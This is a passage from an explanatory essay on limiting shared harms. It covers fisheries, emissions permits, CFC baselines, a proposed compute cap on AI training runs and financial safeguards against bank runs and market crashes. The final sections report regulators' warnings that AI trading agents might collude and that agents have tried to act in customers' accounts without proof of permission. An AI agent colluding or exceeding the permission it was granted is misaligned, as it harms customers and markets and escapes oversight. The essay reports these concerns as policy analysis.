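| **Catch limited to 120, $q$ doubles** | 100 | 600 | 120 | 100 |

Half as many boats catch 50% more fish because they leave more fish in the sea to breed. But a limit on boats works only while the boats stay the same. If their owners double $q$ by installing better sonar and stronger engines, the same 200 boats reduce the stock from 600 to 200, its level under open access. A limit on the catch avoids this problem, because better gear then lets fewer boats catch the same amount.

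But a fixed catch limit can wipe out a stock. The stock grows by 120 a year at both 600 and 400, but by less below 400. If a few bad years push it below 400 and the fleet still takes 120 a year, the stock keeps shrinking until no fish are left. Managers therefore have to lower the limit when the stock shrinks, so they need to know its size. If they mean to take 20% of the stock each year but think it is twice as large as it is, they take 40%, and the stock falls to 200, as it did when $q$ doubled.

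### Newfoundland cod

Fleets from several countries caught about 800,000 tons of cod off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1968. Canada claimed control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, sent most foreign boats away and set an annual catch limit meant to equal about a fifth of the stock. From the early 1980s it also divided the offshore part of that limit among fishing companies. The stock still collapsed, and about 30,000 people lost their work when the government closed the fishery in July 1992.

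The limit had been far too high. Government scientists had judged the stock partly by how much trawlers caught per hour, but cod crowd together even when their numbers fall, and the crews were getting better at finding them. Catch rates therefore stayed high while the stock shrank. By 1989 the scientists had noticed their error and advised a limit of 125,000 tons under the existing rule. The government feared job losses and set it at 235,000. Some researchers also blame unusually cold water, though most consider overfishing the main cause. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, but only on a small scale.

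*Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* (Britten, Duarte and Worm, 2021) cites the cod in warning that short-term incentives favor the most optimistic estimate of a stock. A cap moves those incentives from the fishing grounds to the meeting where officials set its level.

### Catch shares

A limit on the total catch also leads boats to race to catch fish before the fleet reaches the limit. Alaska's halibut season had shrunk to two or three days a year by the early 1990s. In 1995 the government gave each boat owner a fixed percentage of the total, and the season lengthened to about eight months.

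These percentages are called catch shares, or individual transferable quotas if their owners can sell them. They stop the race because nobody else can take an owner's fish. They may also make owners more careful, since a growing stock allows a higher total catch, which makes each share more valuable.

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello et al., 2008) tested this idea using data from 1950 to 2003 on 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted transferable quotas. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10% of its highest earlier catch. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by that measure, but those with quotas had collapsed about half as often as the rest.

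Fisheries that adopt quotas may have been healthier or better run to begin with, and many are in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello and colleagues therefore matched them with fisheries in the same ecosystem, or with the same kind of fish, that were about as likely to adopt quotas. This narrowed the gap in collapse rates from about 14 percentage points to 7. Each further year under quotas lowered the chance of collapse by about another half a percentage point, which roughly canceled the upward trend seen in other fisheries. Costello's team calculated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse by 2003.

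That last figure is the least reliable, because it assumes that quotas would work as well in countries that can't count landings or punish cheats. There are also two problems with the main result:

- **The measure of collapse.** Catches can fall because managers protect a stock or because buyers lose interest. Costello and colleagues knew this, and argued that counting too many collapses would make their test stricter. But quotas also keep catches steady, which makes a fall to a tenth of the record less likely whatever happens to the fish. When Essington compared 15 North American programs in 2010, he found that catch shares mainly made fishing more stable, with little effect on the average size of stocks. Chu (2009) found that 12 of 20 stocks grew after their fisheries adopted transferable quotas, while the other eight kept shrinking.
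- **The comparison group.** Fisheries with transferable quotas also have a limit on the total catch and someone who checks landings, and many of the other 11,000 had neither. The study therefore supports the whole package. It can't show how much of the benefit comes from dividing the catch.

There is better evidence that catch shares slow the race to fish. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith compared 39 American fisheries with catch shares to similar ones without them, and reported in 2017 that shares lengthened the season on average. Shares also have social drawbacks. Larger companies often buy out small ones, and the first owners usually receive a valuable asset for free.

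### Managed and unmanaged stocks

Hilborn and colleagues (2020) looked at management more broadly in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, using data on the stocks that scientists formally assess, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the sizes that managers aim for. In regions with weaker management, fleets took about three times as large a share of the fish each year, and stocks were about half as abundant.

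Britten and colleagues calculated the average for assessed stocks in ten reasonable ways, and four of them showed that the stocks had not yet recovered. The methods differ partly in whether a huge stock counts for more than a small one, which makes sense for measuring the food supply but less for measuring the variety of species. Up to 48% of individual stocks were still below their targets. Governments also look after assessed stocks best, so we can infer little from them about the other half of the catch.

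The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) covers more of the world, and its figures are worse. In June 2026 it classed 37.6% of stocks as overfished (Mongabay, *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par*, 2026), compared with 35.5% a year earlier (Farming News, *FAO releases the most detailed global assessment of marine fish stocks*). In the Northeast Pacific, where management is strong, 92.7% of stocks were at sustainable levels in the earlier review. Large and valuable stocks tend to do better, and sustainable stocks supply 72.6% of the assessed catch. The FAO's fisheries director, Manuel Barange, told Mongabay that setting up proper management for a cheap fish like Senegal's sardinella would be "financially crippling".

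Together, these studies make a fairly strong case that capping the catch works where a government can afford to count fish and enforce the cap. None of them is an experiment, and countries with good fisheries agencies differ from the rest in many other ways. But the pattern appears in several data sets, and the model predicts it.

### Ostrom's principles and the problem of size

Some groups have managed a shared resource without a government to set the limit. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishers had fought over the best spots. In the 1970s they began to list the spots and draw lots for them each September. Each day, every boat moved to the next spot, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Nobody had to pay for guards, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot had a strong reason to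 object if someone else was there.

Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
- Most of the users can take part in changing the rules.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offenses.
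- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government respects the group's right to make its own rules.
- In larger systems, small groups operate within bigger ones.

These principles came from cases that had already succeeded or failed, so they might describe success without explaining it. Experiments can test them one at a time. In *Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024), 288 students harvested a simulated resource for real money. Groups that could talk from the start soon agreed to hold back, but they never learned to use penalties well. Groups that started with penalties but couldn't talk misused them. When a facilitator later prompted some of these groups to discuss whether and why to punish, they coordinated their penalties and looked after the resource better. Without that help, many drew the wrong lesson and gave up on enforcement.

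The principles become harder to meet as a group grows. In a group of $n$, a fisher who confronts a cheat bears all the trouble but gets only $1/n$ of the benefit. In Alanya the rotation solved this, because the fisher who confronted a cheat was defending their own spot. No such arrangement exists for carbon dioxide, which harms everyone a little. Ostrom and four colleagues wrote in 1999 that global resources bring further problems. Users differ more in culture and interests, change comes faster, and a treaty needs the consent of each country it binds. People also can't learn by trial and error as villages did, because there is only one planet to experiment on.

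### Emissions permits

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, caps the total emissions of thousands of companies. It covers power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, since 2024, shipping, which produce about 40% of the EU's emissions. The cap falls each year, and the EU issues one permit for each ton of carbon dioxide under it. It auctions many permits and gives others away. Every year, a company has to hand in a permit for each ton it emitted. If it falls short, it pays a fine of more than €100 a ton and still owes the missing permits.

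Companies may trade permits, which lowers the cost of meeting the cap. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons and each get 80 permits. The first can cut emissions for €20 a ton and the second for €80. If each cuts 20 tons, they spend €2,000 in total. If the first cuts 40 tons and sells its 20 spare permits to the second, the cuts cost €800 in total, and the plants' combined emissions are still 160 tons.

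The cap was too loose at first. National governments decided how many permits their own industries would get and relied on companies' forecasts, which were too high. In April 2006 the first audited figures revealed the surplus. The price of a permit fell by more than half within weeks and was close to zero by late 2007. A second surplus built up after 2008, as the recession reduced output and companies bought cheap foreign credits, including those from the HFC-23 factories described earlier. By 2013 companies held about 2 billion spare permits, roughly a year's emissions, and the price was below €5.

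The EU then took over setting the cap and, from 2019, automatically put part of any large surplus into a reserve. The price briefly passed €100 in 2023.

Even the loose cap seems to have had some effect. Bayer and Aklin (2020) compared covered industries with those left out and estimated that the system prevented about 1.2 billion tons of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared similar plants inside and outside the system in four countries and estimated a reduction of about 10% between 2005 and 2012. Emissions from the covered sectors have roughly halved since 2005, but part of that drop is due to subsidies for wind and solar power. Some production may also have moved abroad, which the carbon border charge is meant to discourage.

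The owner of a fishing share benefits when the stock recovers, but a power company's emissions permits don't gain value from a cooler climate. They are valuable only because the EU measures emissions and fines companies that emit more than their permits allow. Europe already had courts, inspectors and tax offices to do this before it had a carbon market, but no such authority exists for the world as a whole.

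### Raising output before the baseline

Authorities often divide a cap according to past use, which gives anyone who expects such a cap a reason to expand first. Developing countries had this incentive with HFCs. CFC producers may have expanded for the same reason before the Montreal Protocol, which set each country's limits as a percentage of its 1986 level. Companies had some warning, because governments had agreed in March 1985 to negotiate a binding treaty.

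*Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) looked for signs of this in production figures from 1958 to 1987. It estimated how many tons US producers added for each extra ton produced elsewhere, and vice versa.

| | 1958–74 | 1975–82 | 1983–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US producers** | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| **Producers elsewhere, mainly Europe and Japan** | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.78 |

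Over time, American producers responded less strongly and the others more strongly. Auffhammer and colleagues calculated that these shifts added a net 200,000 tons or so of CFCs in the years just before the treaty. That is roughly 1% of all the CFCs ever made.

The treaty probably caused only part of this increase. Most of the change had already happened by 1982, before negotiations over limits began, and a likely reason is the American ban on CFC spray cans in 1978. The 200,000 tons measure the whole shift since 1974, not just the last step. The study also had only thirty years of data and treated all producers outside the United States as one, so it is only suggestive evidence of a modest effect.

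Negotiators can prevent this by choosing a base year that is already over when talks begin. For most countries, Kyoto used 1990, seven years before the treaty. But an old base year can be badly out of date, which is how Russia came to have such a large unused allowance.

### A limit on training runs

The most detailed proposal for limiting AI in this way is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI that far surpasses people likely to cause human extinction. The draft treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Fine-tuning and other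 later training would also count. If a model already existed when the treaty took effect, developers could use no more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train it further.

The ban would apply even to some models that took less compute to train than ones already in use. DeepSeek used about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded $10^{24}$. People could keep using these existing models. Unlike the early European cap, which was higher than companies' actual emissions, this one is strict enough to matter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes to block training above a threshold, either by controlling the supply of chips or by building limits into the hardware.

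This limit applies to each training run rather than to the total, which makes sense because the danger from training depends largely on how much compute goes into a single model. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever factory emits it, so companies can trade emissions permits freely. But if ten AI developers could sell their training permits to an eleventh, trade would help create the model the limit was meant to prevent. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) does propose tradable permits for AI, but only for running models, and it exempts training to avoid hindering research. Its purpose is to make AI more efficient, not to limit the compute that goes into any one model.

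### Better algorithms are like better boats

Compute is an input, like boats in the fishery model, and an AI model's capabilities are the equivalent of the catch. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they chose compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Progress in algorithms has the same effect as a rise in $q$, since it lets developers get more capability from the same number of operations.

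Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would allow the same capability after three years as a limit of $2.7\times10^{25}$ would have allowed at the start. To hold capability constant, governments would have to keep lowering both the limit and the number of chips people can keep unmonitored. The draft sets that number at 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025.

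| Years after the start | Limit on a training run (FLOP) | Chips allowed without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{24}$ | 16 |
| 1 | $3.3\times10^{23}$ | 5 |
| 2 | $1.1\times10^{23}$ | 2 |
| 3 | $3.7\times10^{22}$ | fewer than 1 |
| 4 | $1.2\times10^{22}$ | fewer than 1 |

After about four years, the ban would begin at the level where monitoring begins today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

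The threefold rate might not continue under a strict limit. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the measured gains since 2012 came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. But AI systems that do research could speed up progress. Scher and colleagues concede that if existing models could substantially automate AI research, the treaty would have to restrict how people run models as well as how they train them.

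Their answer is to restrict the research itself. Training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and governments would ban work on better ones. They would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the necessary skills. Fisheries regulators also ban some kinds of gear, but a net is easier to detect than a better training method, which may be a few lines of code that a researcher could work on at home. This is the weakest part of the plan, but without it the limit would steadily lose its effect.

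The procedure for changing the limit adds to the problem. The director of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. If the limit has to fall every year, either government could undo each reduction by refusing to approve it. Europe's emissions cap falls each year without a new vote. A compute treaty could set a similar schedule, so that the limit would keep falling unless governments agreed to stop it.

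### Rushing to train, and finding the chips

A single threshold for everyone gives no one a larger share for past compute use, which removes the incentive that CFC producers had but creates others. Because models trained before the treaty stay legal, a developer expecting it would have a reason to finish its largest training runs first. Chip owners would also have a reason to hide some chips before the first inventory, which the draft requires within 120 days. A government could discourage the rush to train by banning the use of models trained after an earlier date, but it could not recall a model whose weights were already public.

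Both the United States and China would have inspectors at each site where a developer trained a model above $10^{22}$ FLOP, and either country could refuse permission. This suits governments that don't trust each other, since neither would have to rely on a neutral agency. It also resembles Alanya, where the people who suffered from cheating did the monitoring. Few enough developers train the largest models that each could watch the others. But Alanya's fishers had about a decade to work out their rules, and a fisher who was cheated lost a day's catch. A country that secretly broke a compute treaty might gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed.

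Large data centers are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that detecting hidden chips is the first task to become impossible as the limit falls. Better algorithms make smaller clusters dangerous each year, which weakens the limit and makes it harder to enforce. Inspectors therefore have the best chance of finding dangerous clusters if the treaty begins early.

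### When to lift the limit

A fishery manager can raise the quota when the stock recovers, but the conditions for relaxing a limit on AI are much less clear. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They think this could take decades.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at eight treaties on arms and the environment, including the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specifies what would have to be achieved for the treaty to end. Most only explain how a country can leave. He then graded possible conditions for raising a compute limit on accuracy, meaning how well each condition tracks the real danger, and on verifiability, meaning how easily governments could agree that it had been met.

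| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixed period has passed** | Low | High |
| **No harmful AI incidents have occurred** | Medium | High |
| **Countries have set up a joint AI project** | Medium | High |
| **Safety research and other preparations have advanced enough** | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgments, but choosing a condition for lifting the limit is a real problem. A date is easy to check but unrelated to safety. An absence of incidents among restricted systems is weak evidence about unrestricted ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety research is the most relevant condition, but developers with money at stake would push for a generous assessment of it, as the fishing industry did with estimates of cod stocks.

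Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties still disagreed at the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A country could leave on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a company has built a large data center. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments agreed to study the problem before they agreed on any cuts, but the limit on AI would apply from the first day.

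Both plans are weakest when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan the limit eventually ends, so a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues the limit stays until the United States and China both agree to raise it, so either could keep it in place after the danger had passed. Governments would probably find Finke's plan easier to sign because it commits them to less. But if alignment proves as hard as Scher and colleagues expect, five to seven years would not be enough.

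## Buffers, pauses and orderly failure: how finance contains fast chain reactions

Caps suit harms that build up over years, because officials have time to count fish or emissions and adjust the limit, but a financial panic can make a bank fail in two days. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow called systems like this "tightly coupled", meaning each step sets off the next so quickly that nobody has time to catch a mistake. Regulators therefore set up most of their defenses in advance, to add slack or to interrupt the chain reaction.

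### A bank run and a fire sale

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money out for years. Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (2000), a reprint of a 1983 article, explains why this is both useful and fragile. Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) gives a numerical example of the model. A hundred people each deposit $1. The bank invests the money in projects that pay $2 per dollar at the end, but only $1 if cashed in early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. Cautious people prefer this to owning a project themselves because it pays more if they turn out to need the money early.

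If only those 25 withdraw, the bank cashes in $32 of its projects. The remaining $68 grows to $136, which is $1.81 for each of the other 75. But everyone who withdraws early takes out more than they put in, so further withdrawals leave less for those who wait.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Left for each depositor who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
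| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

A patient depositor who expects 56 withdrawals should wait, and one who expects 57 should run. As in the earlier two-depositor game, two outcomes are stable. Either 25 people withdraw or all of them do. Moving between them takes a large change in expectations, so Diamond thinks a run has to start with something nearly everyone sees. A newspaper story can start a run even if many readers know it is false, because they expect others to act on it.

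History only partly fits the model. A Cato Institute essay argues that Americans emptied sound banks in 1933 because they expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the dollar and wanted gold. Correia, Luck and Verner studied more than 5,000 American bank failures since 1863 and found that most of the banks had been weakening for years. Panics seem to destroy weak banks much more often than healthy ones.

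A fire sale can happen without any depositors. Suppose investment funds own $100 billion of bonds and borrowed $90 billion to buy them, and their lenders require the funds' own money to make up at least 10% of their holdings. If bonds lose 1%, the funds' own money falls from $10 billion to $9 billion, which supports only $90 billion of bonds, so they must sell $9 billion. If every $10 billion sold lowers the price by half a percent, that sale causes another loss and another round of selling. The rounds get smaller and eventually stop, but the total damage depends heavily on how much the funds borrowed.

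| Funds' own money as a share of their bonds | Total fall in price after a 1% shock | Share of bonds sold | Own money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 15% | 17% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 51% | 54% |

A mild chain reaction happened in the second half of 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that hedge funds cutting their debts helped push up French government borrowing costs, though with little effect on other markets.

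### Guarantees and emergency loans

Deposit insurance protects depositors from losses caused by other people's withdrawals. If the government guarantees $1.81 to everyone who waits, patient depositors can ignore how many others withdraw. Diamond points out that a government can make this promise without holding reserves, because it can raise taxes if it ever has to pay, whereas a private insurer might fail in the same panic.

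A bank can also stop a run by refusing to pay more than 25 people early. That works in the model because everyone knows that exactly 25 need the money. Real banks don't know the number, so they would turn away some people with rent to pay. Depositors who merely suspect that the bank will stop paying also have a reason to withdraw their money before it does.

Central-bank loans let a bank pay its depositors without liquidating its investments. The best evidence for them comes from Mississippi, which is split between two districts of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. When panic spread in late 1930, the Atlanta Fed lent freely to banks in the south of the state, while the St. Louis Fed, which covered the north, did not. Richardson and Troost (2009) found that fewer banks failed in the south. The banks in the two halves were otherwise similar, which makes this one of the few natural experiments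 on any intervention in the five fields.

The main drawback of guarantees is moral hazard, where people take more risk because someone else will bear the loss. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business explains that an insured bank can make riskier investments without setting off a run. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where supervision was weak. A later study by Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu found that deposit insurance was associated with more risk-taking before 2008 but steadier banks during the crisis. Governments that insure deposits therefore need to limit what banks do with them.

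### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though the United States had all these safeguards. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 the losses it had not yet recorded in its accounts were nearly as large as its capital.

On March 8 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and queued another $100 billion in withdrawals for March 10. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

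Deposit insurance did little because it covered only $250,000 per customer, and about 94% of the bank's deposits were above that limit. The Federal Reserve was willing to lend, but the bank had not prepared enough of its bonds to use as collateral. Its customers were also unusually alike, mostly technology companies that shared investors and group chats. Diamond had written that a bank is safer if its depositors don't all follow the same news. Cookson and colleagues later found that banks discussed more on Twitter lost more of their stock market value during the panic.

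On March 12 the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against the full face value of their bonds. These measures calmed most of the panic, although another large bank, First Republic, failed in May. They probably also led large depositors to expect a rescue.

### Buffers that rise in booms

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners. It absorbs losses, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it has to sell anything. But a fixed capital requirement can start a fire sale. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans and must keep capital of 12%. If it loses $2, it has $10 of capital left, which supports only $83 of loans, so it has to shed about $15. If the regulator then lowers the requirement to 10%, the bank doesn't need to shed any.

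Regulators raise the countercyclical capital buffer in good years, when profits make capital easy to build up, and release it in a slump. Britain cut its buffer to zero in March 2020 and later rebuilt it to 2% of banks' risk-weighted assets. The Bank of England kept it there in the autumn of 2026, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

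The buffer is a macroprudential rule, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable and not just a single bank. Spain introduced an early version in 2000 that made banks set money aside in booms. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues compared Spanish banks that entered the crisis with larger and smaller reserves. For each extra percentage point of buffer, credit to companies was about 9 points higher, and the companies kept more of their workers. But the reserves were much too small for the housing crash that followed, and Spain needed about €41 billion from other euro countries to rescue its banks.

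Studies of many countries find weaker effects. In 2020, Araujo and colleagues pooled more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies and found that macroprudential rules slow credit growth but have a smaller and less certain effect on house prices. Such studies may understate the benefit, because governments usually tighten the rules when credit is already growing fast.

Strict rules can also cause leakage by pushing lending to firms they don't cover. When British regulators raised capital requirements for particular banks between 1998 and 2007, those banks lent less, but branches of foreign banks outside the rules lent more. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek estimated that this offset about a third of the reduction. In the United States, Buchak and colleagues attributed around 60% of the growth of non-bank mortgage lenders between 2007 and 2015 to heavier regulation of banks. These lenders have fewer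 safeguards than banks because they have no insured deposits and usually can't borrow from the central bank.

Banks also press governments to relax the rules once a crisis is over. In a December 2025 report, the Bank of England said it considered British banks well capitalized and announced the first cut in their capital requirements since 2008. The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* pointed out that the same report warned that threats to the financial system had grown.

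### Stopping the market

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, at any price. High-frequency traders, whose computers hold a position for seconds, bought the contracts and traded them among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell by 5% in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

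At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. According to the IFM, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but nobody could complete a trade. The FIA, a futures industry association, explains that many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can trigger the next. The pause is meant to give buyers time to arrive and absorb those orders. The price began to recover as soon as trading resumed.

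CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in doing so, and automatic pauses come after extreme falls, when some rebound is likely anyway. Still, the fall stopped at the same second as the pause, so a coincidence seems unlikely.

The pause did not stabilise the shares themselves. Many trading firms had their own safety limits and withdrew when prices moved too much. Each firm's precaution was reasonable, but together they left very few buyers and sellers. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that, as a result, some shares changed hands for less than a penny and others for $100,000. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares when no other exchange did. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected this had worsened the problem, because orders could move to exchanges with even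 fewer buyers.

Regulators then introduced trading pauses for individual shares, under a plan that the SEC, the US stock market regulator, had announced within weeks. The pauses did poorly in their first severe test. On August 24, 2015, they halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while trading was paused in some of the shares it held, and the prices of many funds "appeared to come unhinged from their underlying value", according to Encyclopedia.pub.

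China's experience was worse. From January 4, 2016, its exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day. On January 7 it hit the 5% limit within 15 minutes of opening and the 7% limit almost as soon as trading resumed. Regulators dropped the rule that evening.

Investors who saw the index approaching a 7% fall sold quickly to avoid being stuck with their shares overnight, which pushed the fall to 7%. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues later showed in a model that a halt can lower prices and make them more volatile as the limit gets close. Depositors rush to withdraw their money from a bank that might close for the same reason. The American limits leave more room, with a 15-minute halt at 7% and another at 13%. The market's fall reached 7% on four days in March 2020 but never 13%.

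These cases suggest that a pause works when willing buyers exist but have not had time to act. If investors really want to get out, a pause only delays them, and expecting one makes them hurry. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee judged that the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news.

### Letting a large bank fail

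Governments often rescue very large banks because they fear what a collapse would do to everyone else. Lenders who expect a rescue charge these banks less interest, which helps them grow even larger. Since 2008, regulators have tried to end this by making it possible for a large bank to fail without a fire sale. Each large bank has to plan how it would be wound up and issue bonds that regulators can convert into shares.

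Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $5 of capital, $10 of these bonds, and $85 of deposits and other debts. If it loses $8, the owners lose their entire $5 and the bondholders lose $3. Regulators turn the remaining $7 of bonds into new shares over a weekend. On Monday the bank opens with $92 of assets, $7 of capital and the same $85 of deposits and other debts, without having sold any assets.

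The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, evaluated the reforms in 2021. It found that large banks held more capital and that their borrowing-cost advantage had shrunk but not disappeared. The procedure had worked on a medium-sized bank in 2017, when European regulators wiped out the owners and junior bondholders of Spain's Banco Popular and sold it overnight for €1. But no government had tried it on one of the largest banks.

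A government that has a plan for letting a bank fail may still be afraid to use it. When customers were leaving Credit Suisse in March 2023, the Swiss government had such a plan ready but set it aside, partly because it feared a wider panic. Instead it arranged a sale to the bank's rival UBS, backed by large public guarantees. Holders of some riskier bonds lost about 16 billion francs, while shareholders still received 3 billion. Depositors were safe and the panic did not spread, but Switzerland now has one giant bank in place of two.

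### When AI agents share a model

AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf with little supervision, could speed up both chains. Many of them also run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can appear in thousands of products at once. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing on a question with four options would make their wrong answers match a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

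This makes the usual remedy, a second opinion, less effective. Suppose three agents check each payment at a bank, and each misses one fraud in ten. All three would miss only one fraud in a thousand if their mistakes were unrelated, but they could all miss one in ten if they shared a blind spot. The bank could then mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that traders who rely on similar models could all react to news in the same way. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he also said AI agents might notice signs of trouble, or a better interest rate, and move customers' deposits before banks and regulators could respond. Large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof of permission.

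Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make a bank run by AI agents unlikely any time soon. Deposit insurance also makes one less likely, because an agent has no need to withdraw a government-guaranteed deposit for fear of losing it. But agents that move money for an extra half a percent of interest would still drain a bank, and companies with large uninsured deposits have both reasons to leave.

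Authorities have so far mostly studied the problem. In April 2025, the Bank of England identified AI trading and firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers as areas of concern. A year later its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that this could change quickly. She also described simulations meant to show when trading agents start to copy one another. The British government can place a supplier whose failure would endanger the financial system under special oversight, but it had not yet done so for any company.

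By the summer the warnings had become more urgent. Seers (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms said they already used AI agents. In June the FSB called on financial institutions to build safeguards against AI risks (PYMNTS, 2026, *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board*). In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, told firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). In November the Bank of England's Jonathan Hall said that trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*), a danger that pricing algorithms also raise in ordinary markets.

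### Borrowing the safeguards

**Rate limits.** A limit on how much an agent can do in a minute would help contain a single runaway program. The seller in 2010 could have set a minimum price or a maximum speed but set neither. Such limits would help much less in a run, because each depositor acts only once. If a million customers' agents each withdraw $5,000, they take out $5 billion, though no single withdrawal is unusual. A limit on total withdrawals would catch this, but reaching it would suspend withdrawals, and fast agents would try to get money out before that happened.

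**Staged release.** In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. It now releases updates of this type in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few machines first. AI developers can do the same with new models. But some failures appear only when many people use the same agent. In the bank model, if five patient depositors use an agent that withdraws at any hint of trouble, 30 people withdraw in total and the bank survives. If 35 use it, 60 withdraw, which is past the tipping point. A trial with a few users would find nothing wrong, and only a simulation of the kind Breeden described could give a warning.

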